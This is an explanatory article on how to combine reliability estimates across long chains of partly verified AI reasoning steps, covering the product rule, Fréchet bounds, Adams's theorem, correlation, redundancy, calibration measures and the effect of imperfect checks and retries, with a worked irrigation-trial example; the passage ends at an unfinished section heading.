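# Propagating confidence through long chains of partly verified AI reasoning steps

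## Chains of mixed steps and what confidence in them means

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often work through many steps before they answer a question. In these steps they write text, query databases, run code and submit proofs to checking programs. Some steps have strong guarantees, while others have no support except that the model wrote them. Propagating confidence means estimating how likely each step is to be correct, then using those estimates to work out how much to trust the conclusion. Measurement scientists and safety engineers have long faced the same problem, because they often have to give a single figure for a result whose parts differ in quality.

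### A chain with four steps

In an invented example, an agricultural agency asks a model whether a new irrigation schedule raised wheat yields in a trial of 40 plots. The model fetches the yields from the agency's table. It then writes and runs a program that subtracts the average yield under the old schedule from the average under the new one, and gets 0.4 tonnes per hectare. Next, it uses a lemma that this difference is an unbiased estimate of the new schedule's average effect if plots are assigned to schedules at random. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules of a formal logic, has accepted the lemma's proof. Finally, the model writes in prose that the new schedule raised yields.

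Each of these is a step, meaning one inference, computation or retrieval that adds a claim to the chain. The chain consists of the steps leading to the conclusion and a record of which relies on which. The computation relies on the fetched yields, the lemma relies on neither, and the interpretation relies on the computation and the lemma. Drawing an arrow for each reliance turns the chain into a dependency graph, which branches but has no loops. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) draws an arrow from one step to another when answering the later question requires the earlier answer, so the graph records the flow of data rather than the order of writing. Moving the lemma from third place in the text to the front would not change the graph. Merge points such as the interpretation need particular care, because one wrong arrow there can introduce an error into the final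 answer.

Models seldom write this graph down, so someone has to reconstruct it. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) defined the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, and asked models to find them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found 94% of the premises in grade-school problems and 90% in competition problems, though only 69% of the premises it named in the competition problems were real ones. Newer models may well do better. A missing arrow is worse than a superfluous one, because it leaves a real dependence out of every later calculation, while a superfluous arrow gives a checker more to read.

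Steps also differ in provenance, meaning how the system obtained them. The lemma is formally checked. The fetched yields and the difference of averages are tool-computed, a label that covers both retrieval and calculation. The interpretation is model-generated. The labels matter because these steps fail in different ways, and evidence about one failure is of little use in assessing another. Tools can return noisy, partial or stale results, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model cannot estimate that error by introspection. The model's certainty would not reveal, for example, that the table holds last year's yields.

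A provenance label covers less than it may seem to. Running a program establishes its output, but not that a difference of averages was the right thing to compute, which is a separate, model-generated claim. Similarly, the proof assistant checks the lemma, but not whether chance decided the treatment of these 40 plots. A farmer may have put the new schedule on the best land. A careful record enters these two claims as separate steps, which turns the four steps into six. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) similarly divides scientific arguments into theory, model and calculation, since a calculation can be flawless even when the model does not fit the case.

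### Step, chain and conclusion

Confidence in the irrigation result can mean any of three probabilities. Step reliability is the probability that a particular step is correct. Chain reliability, R, is the probability that every step the conclusion needs is correct, so abandoned attempts and side remarks do not count. The third is the probability that the conclusion is true, which can be higher than R because an argument with an incorrect step sometimes reaches a true conclusion. For example, the new schedule might have raised yields even if the program dropped two plots by mistake.

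Ord and colleagues relate the soundness of an argument to the truth of its conclusion with a standard identity. Write A for the event that every needed step is correct and C for the event that the conclusion is true:

P(C) = P(C | A) P(A) + P(C | not A) P(not A)

Here P(A) is R. If correct steps guarantee a true conclusion, P(C | A) equals one. With q for the chance of being right anyway, P(C | not A), the identity becomes

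P(conclusion) = R + (1 − R)q

Suppose the fetch has reliability 0.98, the computation and the lemma 0.99 each, and the interpretation 0.76. If the steps are independent, multiplying these gives the chain's reliability, R = 0.73. If a broken chain would still reach the right conclusion three times in ten, the conclusion has probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 0.81.

The short formula depends on that guarantee, which may not hold for statistical conclusions. If the interpretation counts as correct whenever a competent statistician would draw the same inference from the same numbers, its claim can still be false, because soil varies and 40 plots is a small sample. With P(C | A) at 0.95 instead of 1, confidence in the conclusion drops from 0.81 to 0.77. For the short formula to hold, the last step must count as correct only when its claim is true.

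In the irrigation case the second term adds eight points, but it can also make up nearly all of the total. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, provided its argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They argue that a flaw is more likely to mean the risk is higher than reported than lower, because almost any alternative to an extremely low estimate lies above it. For the same reason, doubt about an argument for a near certainty can only lower confidence in the conclusion. So the first thing needed to assess a chain that ends in a confidence of 0.999999 is an estimate of how often chains like it are flawed.

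### How often a broken argument is right anyway

Mathematics problems with known answers are well suited to estimating q, because graders can score the answer and the derivation separately. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts solutions in which a small model reached the right answer through unsound reasoning into six kinds. In some, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks for the absolute value. In others, an invalid calculation happens to give the right number, as when the model cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The model may also divide by x without checking that x is not zero, assume without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral when it happens to be, or test a few cases and state a general rule that happens to hold. In the "miracle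 steps" of the title, the right expression appears after lines that do not lead to it.

Memorization probably explains many of the miracle steps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other kinds of unsound solution. If memorization is the explanation, q depends heavily on whether the answer was already in circulation when the model was trained, and a value estimated from competition problems will be too high for a question that nobody has yet answered.

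How often correct answers have valid proofs also varies between models, and answer scores don't show this. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had expert judges grade the proofs behind correct final answers. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored about equally on answers alone, but requiring a valid proof lowered o3's accuracy by almost 30% and Gemini's by only 8%. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared simpler checks with a stronger model's judgment of the full proof on 200 solutions from newer models. Checking only the final answer agreed with that judgment in 73.0% of cases, and also checking that each step was justified raised agreement to 91.5%.

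Such studies usually report the share of correct answers that have a bad derivation, which is not the same as q. In the irrigation illustration, that share is 0.081/0.811, or 10%, while q is 0.3. Calculating q also requires the overall accuracy, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports both. It examines solutions to hard science problems that reach the right answer by guessing, search or enumeration instead of the derivation the problem calls for. Such solutions accounted for between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers for which frontier models got credit. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and 38.0% correctly without a shortcut. Treating 38.0% as R gives a q of 0.101/0.62, or about 0.16. The same calculation for Kimi-K3 gives about 0.09.

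These values are rough and could be off in either direction. The automatic detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had marked, so the true R is probably lower and q higher. But a shortcut is not always a broken argument. In one of the paper's examples, the problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimates their size, tests nearby numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory, but it is still a good argument for the answer, since the numbers are prime and their product is the one required. The shortcut matters when testing what the model can do, but R depends only on whether the conclusion is well supported.

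### Two meanings of a correct step

The discussion so far has treated "correct" as a property of the step itself. In work on process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a reasoning chain, the word can mean either that a step is locally valid, meaning its claim is true and follows from what the step relies on, or that the solution can still succeed from that step, whether or not the step itself is valid. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the two by using "process reward model" only for scores of the current step and "value model" for estimates of the chance of reaching the right answer from there. Other papers don't make this distinction. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the solution so far.

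The two meanings can disagree in either direction. A true but irrelevant theorem is locally valid but may not help reach the answer, while the sign error before an absolute value is locally wrong but does no harm. Even under one meaning, a step's label depends on how it is measured. To measure whether a path can still succeed, researchers let a model finish the solution several times from the same point. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual rules for turning these continuations into a label. The first uses the share that reach the right answer, and the second assigns 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. With three successes in eight, the first rule gives 0.375 and the second gives 1. Using a stronger model to finish the solution would raise the share of successes for the same step.

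Local validity is harder to interpret after the first mistake. If the model fetched the wrong column, it may then subtract correctly but with the wrong numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise an accumulation error, and distinguish it from a native error such as a miscalculation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the individual correctness of steps after an error as ill-defined, and labels the solution up to each point instead of the single step. Conditional step reliability, the probability that a step is correct given that every step before it is correct, avoids this difficulty because it excludes steps that follow an error.

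What the scores mean determines how they can be used. Suppose that at each of four steps, 80% of continuations would reach the right answer. The chance of a right final answer is still 0.8, because each score already accounts for the remaining steps. Multiplying the four scores gives 0.41, a meaningless figure. Such scores also count lucky recoveries as successes, so they estimate the probability of the conclusion but provide little information about R. According to Lin and colleagues, whether a step met its local goal is easier to observe during the work, while whether success is still possible can be combined consistently across the whole run but can't be observed until the run ends.

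### Calibration

Confidence figures are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that claims given 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time. Two common measures of this in the literature are the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. ECE groups claims by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of claims that were correct, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one.

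Suppose a system scores ten steps. It gives five of them 0.9, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five 0.6, and two of those are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.225. For comparison, we could give all ten steps 0.6, the overall share of correct steps, or keep the system's two groups but relabel them with their observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.4.

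| Scores given to the ten steps | ECE | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for every step | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The constant forecast has a perfect ECE and is useless, since it gives no hint which of the ten steps to recheck. The Brier score puts it last, behind the overconfident original. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the reason in a few lines. Let p be the confidence stated in a group, f the share correct in it, and m the share correct overall. The group's average squared error is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), and averaging over groups gives

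Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. It is usually called "reliability", but it does not measure the reliability of a step. The second term, resolution, measures how well the scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones, and it is zero for a constant forecast. The third depends only on how many steps were correct. For the original scores, the sum is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

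Relabelling removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. *Calibeating* (2022) notes that the result, here 0.20, is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the groups can reach. Miscalibration is therefore the easier fault to fix, given enough past cases to relabel from, but ten are far too few. Even with many cases, the ECE varies with the number of groups and where their borders are drawn, and Lin and colleagues warn that these choices can change which method scores best.

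The result of a calibration test also depends on what the grader checks. If a system reports the exact chain reliability, 0.73, for each of a thousand chains like the irrigation one, a grader who checks only the conclusions will find about 811 of them true. The grader will then judge the system underconfident by eight points, although every figure it reported was right. Tuning the system to close that gap would make it report 0.81, which is correct for the conclusion but too high for the argument, so anyone who reused the steps elsewhere would trust them too much.

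## Combining step reliabilities: products, bounds and dependence

The figure of 0.73 for the irrigation chain came from multiplying four step reliabilities, which is guaranteed to be exact only if the steps are independent. A more general rule holds whether they are or not. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that two steps are both correct is the chance that the first is correct times the chance that the second is correct when the first is. Repeating this for every further step gives the chain rule:

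R = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The factor sₖ is the conditional step reliability of step k. Listing the steps in another order changes the factors but not R.

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, apply the rule to questions that take several lookups, such as one asking for the birth date of the lead actor in a film by a certain director. They count a lookup as correct only if it finds the right person or thing and follows from the lookup before it. If every conditional reliability is at least 1 − ε, then R is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 1 − nε when nε is small.

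The product rule replaces each sₖ with rₖ, the step's unconditional reliability. It is exact when sₖ = rₖ at every step, which independence guarantees. Otherwise it can count the same possible error twice. Suppose the irrigation program gets the right difference in 99% of the runs in which the model fetched the right yields, and never in the others. Then the fetch and the computation are both correct with probability 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.970, which is also the computation's unconditional reliability. The product rule gives 0.98 × 0.970, or 0.951, because both factors include the 2% chance of fetching the wrong yields.

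Testing a step on correct inputs comes closer to measuring sₖ, but those inputs also have to resemble the ones the step will get in the chain. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that an average over standalone inputs may not hold for the results that earlier stages produce. For example, a program that works on tidy test tables may fail on an agency table that is correct but oddly formatted.

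### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Often nobody knows the conditional reliabilities. The unconditional ones still limit R from both sides. Write dₖ for the doubt about step k, 1 − rₖ. The chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the doubts, since the sum counts a run with several errors several times. And R cannot exceed the reliability of the weakest step, because that step is correct in every run in which all the steps are. So

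1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ≤ R ≤ the smallest rₖ

with zero on the left if the subtraction gives a negative number. These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The lower one is the sum of doubts, a term that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use for the same calculation in safety arguments. In the irrigation chain the doubts add up to 0.28, so R lies between 0.72 and 0.76 however the steps depend on each other.

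Longer chains leave much more room. The reliabilities in this table are invented.

| Chain | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 steps at 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps at 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

For 100 steps that are each 0.99 reliable, R can be as low as 0 or as high as 0.99. If exactly one step fails in every run, and each step fails equally often, each step is correct 99% of the time but every run contains an error, so R is 0. If all 100 steps fail together in one run out of a hundred, and none fail in the others, R is 0.99. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the lower bound is zero whenever the average reliability of n steps is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four steps.

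When the total doubt is small, though, the choice between the product and the lower bound hardly matters. If the doubts add up to D, the product exceeds the lower bound by at most D²/2, which is 0.005 when D is 0.1. For such a chain, the sum of doubts is the better figure to report because it gives almost the same result as the product without assuming anything about dependence.

When D is larger, the conditional reliabilities are worth finding. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (2026) has an invented example of a caregiver robot with three safety layers, whose reliabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The lower bound on the probability that all three work is 0.77, and the product is 0.79. But the second layer has a reliability of 0.94 when the first has worked, and the third has a reliability of 0.96 when the first two have,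 so the chain rule gives 0.86.

### Adams's theorem

Logicians arrived at the lower bound by asking how uncertainty about premises affects a conclusion. The theorem is usually named after Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. It states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion, defined as one minus its probability, cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In a valid argument the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. That probability is at least one minus the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the probability that at least one premise is false cannot exceed that sum.

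To apply the theorem to a model's chain, we have to treat uncertain inferences as premises too. If a model derives one claim from two others, the statement "if those two are true, so is this one" becomes a premise with its own uncertainty.

Sometimes logic alone forces the worst case, in which the premises' probabilities of being false add up. The premises "p or q" and "if p then q" together imply q. If we read "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false, the two premises can never both be false. When their probabilities are 6/7 and 5/7, q therefore has probability exactly 1 − (1/7 + 2/7) = 4/7.

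Adams and Levine add a partial converse in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's doubt can be as large as the sum of the premises' doubts, or 1 if the sum is larger. Their best-known illustration is the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. Together, the 100 statements that each ticket will lose imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. This corresponds to the chain with exactly one error per run.

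Adams and Levine do not treat premises with conditional probabilities, but they mention that products of probabilities can replace sums of doubts for such premises. The chain rule is an example. If a hundred steps each have an unconditional reliability of 0.99, the doubts sum to 1 and nothing is guaranteed about the conclusion. If the reliabilities are conditional, R equals 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

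### How correlation changes the product

For two steps, Lin and colleagues write the effect of dependence as a single extra term. If ρ is the correlation between the first step being correct and the second being correct, then

R = r₁r₂ + ρ √(r₁(1 − r₁)) √(r₂(1 − r₂))

Their Proposition 1 uses this to show that the product can be miscalibrated even when every step is calibrated. Suppose one fair coin flip decides the outcome of both steps, and each step is assigned a confidence of 0.5. If both steps succeed on heads, each confidence is calibrated, but the product is 0.25 while the chain succeeds with probability 0.5. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the chain never succeeds. This second case depends on judging each step by its own local goal. If a step counted as correct only when the chain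 could still succeed afterwards, a first step that guaranteed the second would fail would be wrong.

When two steps are both reliable, correlation between them can raise R more than it can lower it. If each has reliability 0.9, the formula gives R = 0.81 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 1 raises R to 0.90. The lowest possible correlation is −1/9, which lowers R only to 0.80, because two events that each happen 90% of the time must happen together at least 80% of the time.

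When step errors are positively dependent, the product of the steps' true reliabilities underestimates the chain's reliability because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. One wrong step already breaks the chain, so more errors in the same run do no further harm. If every step fails in 10% of runs, a ten-step chain is free of errors in 35% of runs when the steps fail independently and in 90% when they always fail together. One would expect positive dependence in a model's reasoning, because a misread question or an unusually hard problem affects many steps at once.

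Proposition 2 covers chains of any length. Let Rₖ be the probability that steps 1 to k are all correct, and ρₖ the correlation between step k being correct and all the steps before it being correct. The gap between R and the product is a sum with one term for each step after the first. Each term depends on how far the step's conditional reliability differs from its unconditional one:

R − r₁r₂…rₙ = sum over k from 2 to n of (s₁…sₖ₋₁)(sₖ − rₖ)(rₖ₊₁…rₙ)

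The formula comes from replacing the r's with s's one at a time and adding up the changes. All the other factors are at most 1, so the gap is no larger than |s₂ − r₂| + … + |sₙ − rₙ|. Each difference in turn depends on the correlation:

sₖ − rₖ = ρₖ √(rₖ(1 − rₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

If three steps each have unconditional reliability 0.9, with a correlation of 0.3 at the second and third, the conditional reliabilities of those two steps are 0.93 and 0.94, and R is 0.787. The product of the unconditional reliabilities is 0.729. The gap is 0.058, and the proposition's upper bound on it is 0.070.

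The limit becomes useless on long chains. Its last square root grows as error-free runs get rarer, from 0.33 when 90% of runs are still free of error to 2.5 when only 13.5% are, as in a chain with conditional reliabilities of 0.9 after 19 steps. For a chain of 20 such steps, Lin and colleagues find that the limit reaches 1 once the correlation is about 0.13. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit gives no information beyond that point. The Fréchet bounds are slightly better here, because with a product of 0.12 and an R between 0 and 0.9 the gap cannot exceed 0.78, but that is hardly useful either.

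The formula for the gap remains exact at any length, but its inputs are hard to estimate in long chains. Of 1,000 such runs, only about 135 would reach the twentieth step without an error, and only those can be used to estimate that step's conditional reliability. Lin and colleagues suggest that with enough labelled runs, it may be better to estimate the success of the whole run directly.

### What data on pairs of steps can add

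Between assuming independence and assuming nothing, one can measure how often steps succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues work through an example with three components, each of reliability 0.6, in which any two succeed together with probability 0.465. The individual reliabilities only place R between 0 and 0.6. The pairs narrow this a good deal. R cannot exceed 0.465, since all three succeeding requires any given two to succeed. For the minimum, call the components A, B and C, and apply the sum of doubts to B and C within the runs where A succeeds:

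R ≥ P(A and B) + P(A and C) − P(A) = 0.330

The product is 0.216, well outside this range. The same paper reports that, with data from a real four-stage system, the guaranteed minimum rose from 0.25 to 0.41 when the calculation included figures for triples of stages as well as for single stages and pairs.

In the three-component example, a standard statistical model of correlated failures gives a single estimate of 0.392, but a true value of 0.330 would fit the same single and paired figures exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model is too optimistic in this way, collecting more data on its inputs makes matters worse, because the confidence interval shrinks around the wrong number.

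### Redundant routes to one claim

All the formulas so far assume that the conclusion needs every step. If there are two complete routes to a claim, one correct route is enough, so support for the claim fails only when both routes do. For independent routes with reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the probability that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)

Two independent routes with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 have a combined reliability of 0.94, which is then used as the reliability of that step in the chain. In the irrigation example, a second independent argument for the interpretation, with a reliability of only 0.6, would raise that step from 0.76 to 0.90 and the whole chain from 0.73 to 0.87. Fetching the yields a second time could raise the chain to at most 0.745, because the fetch was already reliable.

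Positive dependence now lowers the combined reliability because it makes the routes more likely to fail together, so the independent formula overstates it. Two routes at 0.8 give 0.96 if they are independent, 0.88 if the correlation between them is 0.5, and 0.80 if it is 1, when the second route adds nothing. Under any dependence, the combined reliability is guaranteed only to be at least that of the better route. This matters when one model checks its own work, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of the same model mostly failed on the same tasks. In their example of a majority vote among three workers, each with a reliability of 0.61, the vote fails 34% of the time if the workers are independent and about 37% in one scenario that fits the correlations they measured.

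The dependency graph shows some of the dependence between steps, and the calculation can account for it. Suppose two routes start from the same fetched table, which is right with probability 0.8, and the rest of each route has a reliability of 0.75 if the table is right. Each complete route then has a reliability of 0.6, and treating the routes as independent gives a probability of 0.84 that at least one is correct. The true probability can't exceed 0.8, because both routes fail if the table is wrong. Counting the table once gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.75.

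Redundancy can also strengthen the guarantee of Adams's theorem without any assumption of independence. The refined version multiplies each premise's doubt by a weight, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal would make the argument invalid. An indispensable premise has weight 1, each of two interchangeable premises has weight 1/2, and an irrelevant premise has weight 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to an argument from p, q, r and s to "p, and q or r", with doubts of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The plain sum limits the conclusion's doubt to 9/11, and the weighted sum limits it to 3/11.

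With many premises the improvement can be large. Adams and Levine imagine a survey with 1,000 entries of the form "person 1 is a Democrat", each with a doubt of 0.02. The doubt of the claim that all 1,000 people are Democrats could be as high as 1, but the doubt of the claim that more than 900 are Democrats is at most 0.2. On average 20 entries are wrong, and the second claim is false only if at least 100 are wrong. If that happened more than a fifth of the time, the average would be above 20.

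Many redundant steps do not always make a conclusion reliable, however. Suppose a model compares 100 customer records in pairs, judges that every pair belongs to the same person, and concludes that all 100 records do. Each of the 4,950 judgments has a 2% chance of being wrong. If exactly one record always belongs to someone else, and it is equally likely to be any of the 100, that error rate is correct but the conclusion is always false. All 99 judgments involving the odd record are wrong together, which would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Adams and Levine call valid inferences that get all their credibility from assumed independence "deceptively deductive".

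### Multiplying stated confidences

True step reliabilities are rarely available, so working systems usually multiply the confidences that a model states. Writing cₖ for these, Lin and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts:

c₁c₂…cₙ − R = (c₁c₂…cₙ − r₁r₂…rₙ) − (R − r₁r₂…rₙ)

The first bracket is the effect of misstated confidence and the second is the effect of dependence. Small overstatements compound quickly. Ten steps with a true reliability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, but if the stated confidence is 0.98 for each, the product is 0.82. Positive dependence might raise R to 0.45, for example, which would reduce the overstatement to 0.37. Positive dependence therefore cannot be the reason a product of stated confidences is much too high. In one question-answering experiment by Lin and colleagues, the first bracket was about 0.47 and the second only 0.05.

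Confidence scores that vary from case to case can account for some of the dependence between steps. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a reliability of 0.9 at each of two steps, and half are hard, with a reliability of 0.5. Each step's average reliability is 0.7, and multiplying the averages gives 0.49. But if the scores at each step are 0.9 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones, their products are 0.81 and 0.25. These average 0.53, which is the true success rate if only difficulty links the two steps. Multiplying confidence scores therefore requires the steps to be independent given everything the scores already reflect.

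*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) makes this weaker assumption explicit. Its system uses a language model to break the claim that an AI agent completed its task into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. For a bug fix, these might be that the bug is gone and that the change introduced no new ones. The system attaches evidence from the agent's record to each of the smallest claims, has a model give its confidence in each, and multiplies these confidences. On three sets of agent tasks, the best version had an expected calibration error of 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 when the same model gave a single confidence for the whole task.

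King and colleagues also tried averages, the maximum and the Fréchet bounds on the same claims, and the product was the best calibrated of the rules that need no training. This is weak evidence for independence, since their own checks found that the claims often violated it. The product probably did well because two errors offset each other. Models that judged the whole task at once gave most runs more than 90%, and multiplying several numbers that are too high lowers the result. In the best version, which used Qwen-3.8 27B, the product was on the whole no better than a single stated confidence at telling successes from failures, which also suggests that it mostly corrected the overall level. But with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the product was better at telling them apart on all three sets of tasks.

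*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this offsetting. It notes that confidences within one answer are often highly correlated, and gives the example of a wrong ten-step answer with 80% stated for every step. The product is 11%, which is much closer to the truth. The size of this correction depends on the number of steps. If the model had written the same wrong answer in three steps, again with 80% for each, the product would have been 51%. As an alternative to the product, the paper also tries the smallest stated confidence, which corresponds to the upper Fréchet bound.

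This matters less if the product only decides which cases a person should look at. In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026) have a model judge a chatbot's answers in a few steps it chooses, multiply its confidence in each step, and send cases with low products to human reviewers. When the chatbot described a treasure as including silver coins but left out their number and dates, the judge's confidences were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for a product of about 0.1. With a limit of five steps and a threshold of 0.4, the method flagged over 90% of one judge model's wrong verdicts while sending less than 30% of the 300 cases to review. The number of steps still matters, because with a confidence of 0.8 at every step, the product is above the threshold after four steps and below it after five.

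## What passing a check does to a step's reliability

Most systems check at least some of the steps a model writes. They run tests on its code, ask a second model to review its arguments, or send its proofs to a proof assistant, and keep what passes. A step that has passed is more likely to be correct than an unchecked one, and this higher reliability is the one to use when multiplying the reliabilities of the steps in a chain or adding up their chances of error. The increase depends on how reliable the step was before the check, how often the check passes incorrect steps, and how often it rejects correct ones.

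The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong steps that the check lets through. The false rejection rate, g, is the share of correct steps that it turns away. If r is the step's reliability before the check, the step is correct and passes with probability r(1 − g), and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − r)f. Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the sum of the two:

P(correct | passed) = r(1 − g) / [r(1 − g) + (1 − r)f]

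Suppose r is 0.90, f is 0.20 and g is 0.05. Out of 1,000 such steps, 900 are correct and 855 of those pass, while 20 of the 100 wrong ones also pass. So 855 of the 875 steps that pass are correct, a reliability of 0.977.

The rule is easier to apply to odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − g)/f. Here that factor is 4.75, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into nearly 43 to 1. The table shows the effect of four checks on steps with different starting reliabilities.

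| False acceptance | False rejection | Odds multiplied by | 0.50 becomes | 0.90 becomes | 0.99 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.826 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| 0.51 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 0.646 | 0.943 | 0.994 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.514 | 0.905 | 0.991 |

The third row uses measured rates from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), which analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. The rates in the other rows are invented, but real checkers can resemble the one in the last row. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the steps of difficult mathematical arguments, Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct whichever model had written them, so it seldom rejected a good step but missed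 the errors of stronger models.

When wrong steps are rare, passing this check raises a step's reliability only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.998, but over 100 such steps the product of their reliabilities rises from 0.37 to 0.81. However, at a starting reliability of 0.99, about 86% of the steps the check rejects are correct, compared with 36% at 0.90.

The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the steps. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with short test suites, and Iyengar used a longer suite to identify the correct programs. The short tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the tests miss a larger share of its remaining bugs. A rate measured on an old model's work will therefore probably be too low for its successor.

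### Retrying until a step passes

When a check rejects a step, the system can generate it again. In the first illustration, each attempt has a 0.855 probability of being correct and passing and a 0.02 probability of being wrong and passing, so it passes with probability 0.875. A second attempt happens in the remaining 12.5% of cases and adds 0.125 × 0.855 to the first probability and 0.125 × 0.02 to the second. Both grow by the same factor, as they do with every later attempt, so the reliability of an accepted step stays at 0.977 however many attempts the system allows.

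More attempts make it more likely that the system gets an accepted step at all. The chance of ending with a correct step is 0.855 with one attempt, 0.962 with two and 0.975 with three, and it cannot exceed 0.977. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that a weak model whose answers are checked by imperfect tests cannot match a sufficiently strong model, no matter how many attempts it makes. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

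This constancy applies to a single step with fixed chances. When steps vary in difficulty, retrying can make accepted steps less reliable on average. Suppose half the steps are easy, with a reliability of 0.99 per attempt, half are hard, with a reliability of 0.30, and the check has the same error rates as before. With one attempt each, 90% of accepted steps are correct. With unlimited attempts, that falls to 83%, because all the hard steps eventually pass too, and a third of those are wrong. A step that passed on its fifth attempt is almost certainly a hard one and has a reliability of only 0.67. A record of the chain should therefore include how many attempts each step took.

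Rerunning the check on the same step is worse than rewriting the step. If a wrong step has an independent 0.20 chance of passing each time, it passes at least one of five runs with probability 0.67. If a system accepts a step as soon as it passes any of the five runs, the accepted step's reliability is 0.93, compared with 0.977 for a step that passes a single run.

### How rare wrong acceptances must be in a long chain

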